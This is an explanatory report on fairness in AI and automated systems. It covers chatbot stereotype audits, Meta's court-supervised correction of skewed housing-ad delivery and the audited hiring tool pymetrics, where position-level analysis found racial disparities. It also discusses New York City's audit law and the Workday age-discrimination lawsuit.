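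*SAFARI* (2026) measured how often models endorsed stereotypes collected in three African countries. In English, Gemini 3 Pro endorsed 36% of the Kenyan stereotypes, up from 24% for Gemini 2.5, and 21% of the Ghanaian ones, up from 9%. OpenAI's rates changed less between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and fell slightly for Nigeria. But GPT-5.1 endorsed about 20% of the Ghanaian stereotypes in Akan, a language spoken in Ghana, compared with 9% in English, so a company that tests its new model only in English could underestimate the rate by about half.

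### One model for stories and emergency rooms

The same model can write a bedtime story and help a nurse decide which patient to treat first. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that developers can't foresee many of these uses, and therefore advises against holding developers to a fixed target such as the four-fifths rule. It recommends that they publish information others can use to judge fairness in a particular setting. This is sensible, but it moves much of the work to deployers, who may lack the staff or money to do it.

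A chatbot's good result in one use is weak evidence that it will be fair in another. *HALF* (2025), which weights bias by the harm it could do, found no model that was fair across all applications. Models built for step-by-step reasoning showed less bias in high-stakes areas, but in some other areas their outputs varied more with people's demographic traits.

Results can differ widely in medicine. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier audits, including one in which changing only the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage decisions, depending on the model. Some of those changes may be random or medically justified, so the figures are not rates of discrimination. Another audit, which compared the models' priorities with what happened to the patients, found harmful changes linked to age, homelessness and psychiatric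 history, but none linked to race. The rate of stereotypes in everyday chats could not have predicted either result.

Companies can instead restrict how their chatbots are used. OpenAI's policies prohibit certain high-stakes automated decisions that affect people's safety, rights or well-being. But these rules depend on customers following them, and a recruiter who pastes 50 résumés into a chatbot may not think of that as an automated decision.

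### Whether average disparities are now small

The companies' strongest evidence is OpenAI's finding of fewer than one harmful gender stereotype per 1,000 pairs of answers, together with the steep fall after reinforcement learning. Independent research partly supports them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant demographic gap. The audit did detect artificial gaps of known size that they planted in the data, so it was capable of finding gaps. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

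This is good evidence that names alone now make little difference in simple tests, and Karvonen and Marks found the same before they added realistic details. But Vohra and Ravikiran report that the models nearly always recognised a transparent audit. When two applications were identical except for one detail, the models declared a tie, whether the detail was race or a hobby. Real applicants differ in more than one detail, so an employer can't count on the same ties.

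A small average gap can also matter more when few people are selected. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve in each of two groups, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher, which statisticians conventionally call a small effect. If an employer interviews everyone above a cutoff that 10% of the lower-scoring group exceed, it will interview 14% of the other group. The lower selection rate is about 72% of the higher one, which fails the four-fifths rule.

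The companies' claim therefore holds for names in ordinary chats and simple decisions, but not for dialect, where Törnberg found a 31-point gap in hireability across models from nine organisations. To extend the claim to hiring, a company would need to test its model on whole applications, written the way different people write, with the employer's instructions and a realistic number of vacancies. It would also need to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

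## Housing advertisements: Meta's court-supervised correction

A 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department required Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to build a system that changes who sees housing ads while they run. Meta also had to meet numerical targets and let an outside firm check its results every four months. Chatbot companies, by contrast, decide for themselves how to test their models for bias and what to publish. Meta met the targets in every period the firm reported on, but an independent test showed that the system also made ads reach fewer people for the same money.

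### How an ad open to everyone reaches a skewed audience

An advertiser chooses a target audience and a budget, and Meta decides which members of that audience see the ad. Each time there is space for an ad on someone's screen, Meta runs an automatic auction among the ads that could go there. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula that decides the winner: total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad.

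Suppose a landlord bids $5 per click for an ad with a quality score of 0.02, and the best rival ad has a total score of 0.10. If Meta predicts that someone has a 2% chance of clicking, the landlord's ad scores 5 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.12 and wins. For someone with a 1% chance, it scores 0.07 and loses. If Meta's predictions are lower on average for one racial group, fewer people in that group will see the ad, even though the landlord excluded nobody. The budget can also affect who sees the ad, because a small budget will mostly buy views by men if other advertisers bid more to reach women.

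*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) showed that Facebook's ad delivery was skewed. The researchers ran pairs of ads with the same targeting, so that any difference in who saw them came from Facebook's delivery. Facebook told advertisers where an ad's viewers lived but not their race, so the researchers used voter records to build audiences of only Black people in some areas and only white people in others, then inferred viewers' race from their location. They found that the ad's content and the advertiser's budget each contributed significantly to the skew.

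The skew can be large. When Imana and colleagues advertised a hair product associated with Black women, 60–65% of the ad's showings went to Black people, who made up about 42% of the audience it could have reached. ProPublica found advertisers who were surprised to learn they couldn't reach a diverse audience even if they tried.

### From the 2019 charge to the 2022 settlement

Facebook first tried to solve the problem by restricting advertisers. In a March 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, it agreed to limit how they could target housing, job and credit ads. It also applied the limits to its Lookalike tool, which finds people similar to an advertiser's existing customers or employees. Fortune (2019) reports that Facebook also promised to let anyone search its housing ads, including those aimed at other people. But Imana and colleagues cite a 2022 audit that still found demographic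 bias in Lookalike and a related tool, Special Ad Audiences. The remaining data can still indicate someone's sex or race, as it can in résumés stripped of names.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of discrimination in a separate case in 2019. The company chose to have the charge heard in federal court, so HUD passed the case to the Justice Department, according to RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept. Of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*. On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department filed a complaint and announced a settlement. The complaint alleged that the algorithms choosing who received housing ads relied partly on traits protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex.

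The court approved the settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a system that would reduce disparities in delivery. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. That sum is trivial for Meta, so the new system and court supervision mattered more than the penalty.

### How the system changes delivery

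Meta launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for US housing ads in January 2023, more than three years after the charge. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system works.

The VRS switches on when an advertiser labels an ad as housing, and Meta also looks for housing ads that advertisers failed to label. The system first estimates the make-up of the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. People who saw more ads in that time count for more. Meta bases the estimate on a sample of about 6,000 people.

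Once the ad is running, the VRS counts its impressions (each showing of the ad to one person) by group. Users state their sex in their profiles, but the system has to estimate race from surnames and ZIP codes. It updates the counts in batches and adds random noise to each batch to make it harder to work out an individual's race from the totals.

The VRS then adjusts the ad's bids. Before each auction, one program checks whether men or women have received too few impressions, and another does the same for racial groups. Each program also receives a numerical summary of the potential viewer's activity on Meta's platforms, and outputs a yes or no on raising the bid for that person. The bid goes up only if both outputs are yes. In the landlord's case, doubling the bid for the person with a 1% chance of clicking would raise the ad's score from 0.07 to 0.12, enough to win.

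Meta compared two versions of the system in a two-week trial. One could only raise bids, and the other could also lower them for people in groups that had already received more than their share. With the second version, the proportion of housing ads that missed a 10% fairness threshold fell by 76% for sex and 54% for race. With the first, it fell by only 54% and 30%, so showing ads less often to groups that had seen them more accounted for much of the improvement.

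### The measure of variance

Meta and the Justice Department measure an ad's skew by its "variance", the smallest share of the ad's impressions that would have to go to a different group for the actual audience to match the eligible one. This is different from variance in statistics. The formula is V = ½ Σ |e − d|, where e is a group's share of the eligible audience, d is its share of the ad's impressions, and the sum covers all groups.

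| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible audience | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Ad's impressions | 72% | 7% | 12% | 9% |
| Difference, points | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The differences add up to 24 points, and the variance is half of that, 12%. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, 120 of them would have to move from white people to the other groups.

This measure can miss the exclusion of a small group. If Black people made up 8% of the eligible audience and never saw the ad, the variance could be as low as 8%, which is within the 10% threshold. The VRS also measures race and sex separately, so it could miss a skew against Black women. And it only compares audiences within the area the advertiser chose, so an ad aimed at a mostly white region can have a mostly white audience and no variance.

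### The targets and the reviewer's results

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the shares of housing ads that had to stay within variances of 10% and 5%. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same for the rest of the settlement. The table gives the first and last steps for ads with at least 300 impressions, with results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023, 2024).

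| Ads within the threshold | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, verified that Meta met its targets in all five reporting periods from January 2023 to August 2024. Meta also met the slightly higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. But the race targets are lenient, since nearly a fifth of ads can exceed a variance of 10%. In mid-2024 about 16% did. If the system was still reducing that share by 54%, as in Meta's trial, about 35% of ads would have exceeded 10% without it.

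Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. The firm's checks were limited. It recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly the same figures, which confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the accuracy of the totals.

The firm also ran invented users and ads through Meta's software to test the effect of the added noise. The noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of ads within the 5% threshold from 54% to 33%. So noise probably makes Meta's overall results look worse than they are. It also makes the figure for a single ad unreliable. Over 30 runs on identical data, one ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%.

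### An outside test of skew, reach and cost

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS without Meta's help, by running the same ad twice and labelling only one copy as housing. They used ads for a hair product, golf, education, insurance and financial services, because Meta's rules forbid running real housing ads without the label. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex.

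Without the VRS, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The system had less to correct for sex, because the variance without it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

Outsiders cannot see the eligible audience that Meta uses, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads with the VRS on. This favours the VRS, because those ads will be close to their own average. However, a separate check supports the estimate. Meta could match only some of the names in the voter records to accounts, and about 43% of the matched people were Black, compared with the estimate of 42%.

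With the VRS on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. This is probably because Meta has to bid more to reach people it would otherwise have passed over based on its predictions, while the advertiser's budget stays the same. Meta does not tell advertisers how the system changed their bids, so a landlord would not know why an ad had become more expensive.

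A correction can narrow the gap between two groups by showing an ad to fewer people in both, which helps no one. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it when the VRS was on. Missing a hair-product ad matters less than missing a housing ad, and a one-day campaign may not represent a landlord's month-long one. But the settlement didn't require Meta to keep the total audience from shrinking, so its targets wouldn't prevent the same result for housing ads.

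Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the $20 equally among four separate campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex. This reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person, which shows that a fairer audience need not cost as much as it does under the VRS. Landlords could not do this themselves, because Meta does not let housing advertisers target people by race or sex, but Meta could do it for them using the same estimates of race. However, splitting the money equally does not guarantee equal impressions, and the method gets harder to manage as the number of groups grows.

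### What a company could do and still meet the targets

The targets count impressions instead of people. If Meta showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women would have equal shares of the impressions. If they also made up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance would be zero, even though 100 times as many men had seen the ad. Upturn (2025), a US group that campaigns on technology and civil rights, makes the same criticism. Counting each viewer once would fix this problem.

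The targets also count every ad above the minimum size equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political ads, assuming that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern. By their estimate, Meta could leave the largest 19% of ads uncorrected, exempting 79% of all impressions, and still meet the 10% target for race on larger ads. Choosing the same number of ads at random would exempt only 19% of impressions. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but the reviewer could rule it out by checking whether the ads that missed the threshold were unusually large. Separate targets for small and large campaigns would prevent it.

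### Job, credit and education ads

*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced that Meta had extended the VRS to US job and credit ads in October 2023 and would soon use it for housing and job ads in Canada. The settlement did not require either extension, and its targets covered only housing ads.

The voluntary version seems much weaker. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label with three different audiences.

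| Label on the ad | Black people's share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance stayed above 10% for the job and credit labels. This was only one ad, and Meta may treat real job ads differently, but the result was consistent across the audiences. The most obvious difference between the labels is that Meta had agreed to enforceable targets only for housing.

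Meta planned to widen the credit category to cover other financial products, including insurance, and in January 2025 it replaced the credit label with "financial products and services". The change affected the targeting rules, but advertisers cannot tell from the label how strongly the VRS acts.

The VRS did not cover education ads, although earlier research had found racial skew in their delivery. Imana and colleagues included two education ads in their 36 pairs, and the variance for race was above 10% in every test without the VRS. When they labelled the same ads as housing, the variance fell below 10%. The VRS can therefore correct the delivery of education ads, and Meta would mainly have to decide to use it for them.

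### Correcting for race without recording it

To tell whether an ad reaches too few Black people, Meta needs an estimate of how many of its viewers are Black. According to Guidehouse, Meta's user database contains neither self-reported race nor race inferred by Meta. The VRS therefore estimates the racial makeup of an ad's viewers using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines public census figures on surnames and places.

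For example, suppose that 60% of Americans with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a particular ZIP code. The odds that someone with that surname in that ZIP code is Black rather than white are 40 × 3 to 60 × 1, or two to one, which is a probability of 67%. Meta assigns a race when the probability is above 50%, so it would count everyone with that surname and ZIP code as Black and be wrong about a third of them.

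Imana and colleagues cite research showing that errors in estimated race can make disparities look smaller than they are. For example, a Black family with a common surname in a mostly white suburb would probably count as white, so the VRS might not detect it if ads rarely reached families like them. Asking users would give better data, but many might not want to tell Meta their race, and those who answered might differ from those who didn't.

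Meta adds the noise to reduce this privacy risk. Imana and colleagues question how much it helps, because anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate from public figures. They also point out that Meta could blame noise for any discrepancy an auditor found, and that Meta does not state in its public documents how much noise it adds.

The programs that adjust bids never receive an individual's race or sex. But Meta trains them to direct impressions to groups that have received too few, which they can only do by learning which patterns of activity are more common in each group. Behaviour on the platform therefore acts as a proxy for race. The same correlation allowed bias to persist after Facebook restricted its targeting tools, but the VRS uses it to reduce bias. A vendor of hiring tests could not simply copy this method, because US employment law limits adjusting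 scores by group.

### Changing delivery instead of the prediction

Timmaraju and colleagues classify the VRS as post-processing, meaning that it acts after a model has made its predictions. Meta's estimates of who will click stay the same, and the VRS counteracts them auction by auction. An ad without the right label gets no correction. Even a labelled ad starts out skewed, because the system needs some impressions before it can measure anything. In the outside test, the VRS took a few hours to have an effect.

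Retraining the prediction model to be more accurate might not help. If one group clicks on a certain ad less often, even a perfect model will predict fewer clicks from that group, so fewer of its members will see the ad. More fundamentally, clicks are a poor proxy for who would benefit from hearing about a home. Imana and colleagues suggest letting people turn off this kind of personalisation for housing, job and credit ads.

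There is still a good argument for correcting delivery. Part of the skew comes from competition between advertisers, which better click predictions would not fix. The VRS measures the audience that saw the ad, so it can respond to skew whatever the cause. But the correction lasts only as long as Meta keeps the system running.

### After June 2026

The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta kept the VRS running after that date. Meta last updated its announcement page in December 2023, and the Justice Department last updated its online case summary in January 2025. That summary lists five reports by the reviewer, the most recent of which covers the period to August 2024.

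On 11 August 2026, Meta's policies still required advertisers to label these special categories of ad, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. The label used to switch on the VRS, but it also triggers the limits on targeting, so Meta could have kept the requirement just to apply those limits.

Outsiders could repeat the paired test to check whether Meta had turned the system off or weakened it. Imana and colleagues ran 72 ads for at most $20 each, or $1,440 in total. If the copies labelled as housing now reached the same skewed audiences as the other copies, that would be strong evidence that Meta had done so.

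## Hiring assessments: disparities in a tool that had passed its audits

A company that sells hiring tests in the United States can't correct applicants' scores by group the way Meta corrects the delivery of housing ads. The vendor pymetrics instead tried to remove bias from its models before employers used them, and audits supported its claim that it had. In 2026 researchers published an analysis of four years of its recommendations, with each position tested separately. About one position in ten failed the usual US fairness test for Black applicants, and about one in twenty failed it for Asian applicants.

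### From games to a recommendation

Employers sent applicants to the pymetrics website to play 12 or 16 short games, which measured traits such as planning ability, altruism and willingness to take risks. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how pymetrics turned the results into a recommendation. For each client, the company collected game results from at least 50 people who already did the job and trained a model to distinguish them from random profiles in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1. In the company's standard analysis, a score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a lower score meant "do not recommend".

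On average, 58% of the applicants for a position got a recommendation. The rest probably went no further, because positions attracted an average of about 2,400 applications, too many for recruiters to read.

The models used only game results, but they could still favour one group. This happens when groups play differently on average and an employer's staff come mostly from one of them, because the model looks for people who play like the staff. The company therefore aimed to remove bias from each model before release. A vendor can do this by testing a model on people whose race and sex it knows, then removing or giving less weight to the game results that differ between groups. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a survey of what hiring vendors claimed on their websites, shows that pymetrics was already citing the four-fifths rule as its standard.

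### The four-fifths rule and the earlier audits

The four-fifths rule applies to people seeking the same job. If 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants pass a test, the impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, but only if the gap between the two rates is too large to be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues check this with the statistic z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate. They treat the gap as statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. With 40 applicants in each group, rates of 60% and 45% give a z of about 1.3, which could easily be chance. With 400 in each group, z is about 4.2.

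Failing the rule can start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer can defend the test by showing that it is related to the job and that the business needs it. The defence fails if another test would serve the business as well with less harm to the group.

In 2021 a team led by Christo Wilson published an audit of pymetrics, which paid for the work and had some of its own researchers among the authors. Bommasani and colleagues report that the outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained each one during training to avoid adverse impact. This was evidence that pymetrics did what it promised on those seven models, but it had hundreds of others. The company later analysed the selection rates of real applicants and again found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny, but that analysis combined the applications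 to all employers.

### The 2026 study

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made between December 2018 and December 2022. These were real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, unlike the simulated hiring that researchers use to test chatbots. Most of the employers had annual revenues of at least $5 billion, and almost 60% were professional services, finance, manufacturing or technology companies. Most of the jobs were white-collar, though warehouse work and similar manual jobs accounted for about an eighth of the applications.

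The researchers first combined all the applications and got the same result as the company. The lowest selection rate, for Black applicants, was 90% of the highest, for white applicants. They then applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, comparing each group with the group that had the highest selection rate for that position. They excluded a group from a position's analysis if fewer than 30 applicants had reported belonging to it. Because hundreds of tests will produce some failures by chance, they also used a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

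| | Selection rate, all positions combined | Positions that failed the rule | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | Further applications that would have advanced at the top group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

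The last column covers only the positions that failed. If those positions had recommended Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 29,000 more applications from Asian applicants would have advanced, a quarter of those they sent to these positions. The number is smaller for Black applicants because they sent far fewer applications, but it is a larger share of their applications, 29%. Without the correction for chance, the number of failing positions rises to 136 for Black applicants and 75 for Asian applicants.

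The 26% and 15% figures are shares of applications, though some summaries, including Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, give them as shares of applicants. A larger share of people, 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants, applied to at least one position that failed their group.

The problem was concentrated in certain kinds of work and in a few popular positions. After the correction, about 17% of computing and mathematical positions failed Black applicants, compared with 3% of sales positions. About 19 of the 82 positions that failed Black applicants received 80% of the affected applications, so a vendor could have addressed most of the harm by starting with those.

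Few positions failed the 80% rule for women or men as a whole, but 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions that failed it for their subgroup. These shares are higher than the 26% for Black applicants overall partly because dividing people into more groups tends to raise the best-performing group's rate, which makes it harder for every other group to reach 80% of it.

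### How combined figures hide a failure

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 320 of 400 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 240 of 600 (40%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 536 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.96 |

Black applicants do worse for both jobs, and the tool fails the rule for each. It passes easily when the figures are combined, because most of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, for which the tool recommends a larger share of applicants of every race. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

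Combined figures can also hide biases that run in opposite directions. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, gave the example of a model that selects too many of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. She said this was roughly the pattern the researchers found. But only four positions failed for white applicants, so few of the failures had an equally large counterpart in the other direction. The combined figures probably hid the failures mainly because most positions passed and diluted the ones that didn't.

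The US guidelines apply the rule to each job because they assume a single employer is filling it. A vendor's better record in warehouse jobs, especially at another company, doesn't help an applicant for a finance job. But testing each position separately leaves small samples, and a vendor that tests only positions with many applicants will miss failures in the others. A careful audit would report both the combined and the separate figures.

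### One vendor's tool at many employers

When an applicant played the games for one employer, pymetrics stored the results and reused them for any application within 330 days, including those to other employers. In 42 cases, positions at different companies shared a model, so an applicant to both would get the same score. More often the models differed but gave similar weight to the same results.

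About 10% of the people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 42%, the share would have been about 3%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were recommended for none. Most applicants (84%) applied only once. But these figures cover a single vendor, and job seekers usually also apply to employers that use other vendors.

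Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people usually apply for similar jobs. When the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed them, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

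Some agreement between employers is reasonable, since a weak applicant may be weak for many jobs. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejections followed the pattern expected if each company decided independently. But the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had less reason to agree about them. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much of the difference comes from sharing a vendor.

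When many employers use the same hiring tool, it can harm someone by rejecting them everywhere, even without demographic bias. For example, a tool that marks down slow reactions may shut a person out of many companies, and discrimination law may not help because slow reactions are not in themselves a protected trait. If the tool is also biased, a person from the disadvantaged group can face the same bias at one employer after another.

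### Harver's response and the study's limits

*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, did not respond to a request for comment. The radio programme Marketplace could not reach pymetrics either, according to Northeastern University's *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*. Pymetrics had voluntarily given the researchers its data. Their agreement allowed the company to request the removal of confidential information but not to block publication. Pymetrics could also start repairs before any negative findings were published and have those repairs described in the paper, but the paper describes none.

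The data ends in 2022, so the current models may be better or worse. The study covers only one vendor, and a tool that reads résumés may behave differently from one based on games. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the researchers probably undercounted the affected applications. Many applicants lived outside the United States (London was the most common city), so the four-fifths rule is a useful yardstick for their applications but not always the relevant law.

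The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not tell whether the models chose good employees or whether a fairer model would have chosen equally good ones, which matters for whether the gaps were unlawful. They also did not see employers' final decisions. A recruiter could have prevented the harm by ignoring the models' recommendations, but a recruiter with thousands of applications is unlikely to do that.

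The study doesn't explain why models that pymetrics had adjusted still failed. One possible reason is that the applicants for a position differed from the people on whom the company had tested its model. A model can meet the rule on one set of people and fail it on another, so a vendor has to repeat the test on real applicants after release.

### What the law allows a vendor to change

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A vendor therefore could not use the quickest repairs, such as adding 0.05 to every Asian applicant's score or recommending Black applicants at a score of 0.45 and everyone else at 0.5, even if they made the selection rates equal.

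The vendor therefore has to change the test or the model for everyone. It can drop a game on which groups score differently if scores on it do little to predict job performance, or train the model on employees whose work the employer has evaluated instead of on whoever currently holds the job. It can also build several models that predict performance equally well and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. The usual legal argument for such methods is that every applicant still faces the same formula and the same cut-off. Opponents can reply that a designer who chooses a formula for its racial results is taking race into account.

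The timing of a correction also affects its legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after few Black candidates scored well enough. The court said an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for discrimination before it discards results because of race. But it allowed employers to consider how to design a test fairly for all groups before giving it. A vendor that finds a gap after release therefore faces less legal risk if it improves the model for future applicants than if it revises past applicants' results. This makes it harder to give redress to those the old model turned away.

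Another option is to lower the cut-off for everyone, which usually raises the impact ratio because a larger share of every group passes. But recruiters then have more applications to read, and the model itself is no fairer.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace decisions about hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must do the audit no more than a year before the employer uses the tool, and the employer must publish a summary on its website. The audit has to cover sex, race and the combinations of the two, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can comply even if the published results show a large disparity.

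pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* includes the summary of a July 2025 audit by the firm BABL AI, which the company's tool passed. The audit used data from 2024, when 59.0% of Black applicants scored above the cut-off, the highest rate of the four largest racial groups. The lowest was 53.9%, for Asian applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.91. Black applicants had the lowest rate in the earlier data, so the models may have improved. But the mix of jobs may also have changed, and the published figures combine all positions, so they can't show whether individual positions still failed.

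Harver ran the tests itself, and BABL AI checked its methods, documents and samples of the data. The auditors expressly did not certify that the model was free of bias. They also considered only the default cut-off. Clients can choose stricter ones, at which even a small gap in average scores can make the tool fail the rule.

The city's own guidance contributes to the problem with combined figures. It describes vendors giving auditors data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all of that data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure disparities separately for each position.

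Enforcement looks weak, even though the city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found the law had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. When an employer publishes no audit, an applicant can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply.

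### Federal policy since 2025

The four-fifths rule comes from the theory of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its results even if nobody intended to discriminate. This theory suits algorithms, since a vendor rarely sets out to exclude anyone. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order can't repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, and applicants can still sue. But an applicant sees only their own rejection, while a federal agency can demand an employer's records and compare groups.

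States can fill part of the gap. Mills reports that a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. But a private lawsuit is currently the biggest test of the theory in AI hiring.

### The case against Workday

Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the company in a federal court in California in February 2023. He said he had applied for over 100 positions through its software since 2017 and been rejected every time. According to HR Dive, he inferred that a computer had made some of the rejections because they arrived almost at once or in the middle of the night. Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Other plaintiffs have since joined, and the case now also includes claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law,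 the latter of which made news in 2026.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action open to people aged 40 or over, and more than 15,000 have joined. The requirements at this stage are low, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. Workday had argued that its tools affect applicants differently at each employer, but Lin accepted for the time being that using them to score, sort, rank or screen people could count as a single policy. In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends.

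On 22 June 2026 Lin let the claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed, along with a claim that the software can use signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, not because she had found it false.

Workday denies all the allegations. It told Claims Journal (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026) that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". It also says that it tests its products rigorously and that its customers make the hiring decisions. Even if the technology looks only at job qualifications, it could still have a disparate impact. The pymetrics models used only game results, and some still failed the four-fifths rule.

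Workday's better arguments are about evidence. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the age collective and not to let the other claims proceed as class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people. Two companies built the three features at issue, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday counts 112 employers in the plaintiffs' statements that had used one of the features and nearly 500 that had not, and says applicants reported the same outcomes from both. That weakens the claims of people who applied only to employers that had not used the features. But it doesn't show that the features made no difference, because the two groups of employers may have rejected applicants at different rates.

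The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it. Workday has relevant information that the plaintiffs can't get. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the results of the company's own bias tests were confidential because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* advises other companies to run their tests under lawyers' direction so that the results stay confidential. If many do, vendors can continue to say that they test for bias while keeping the results secret.

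### What the case may settle about vendors

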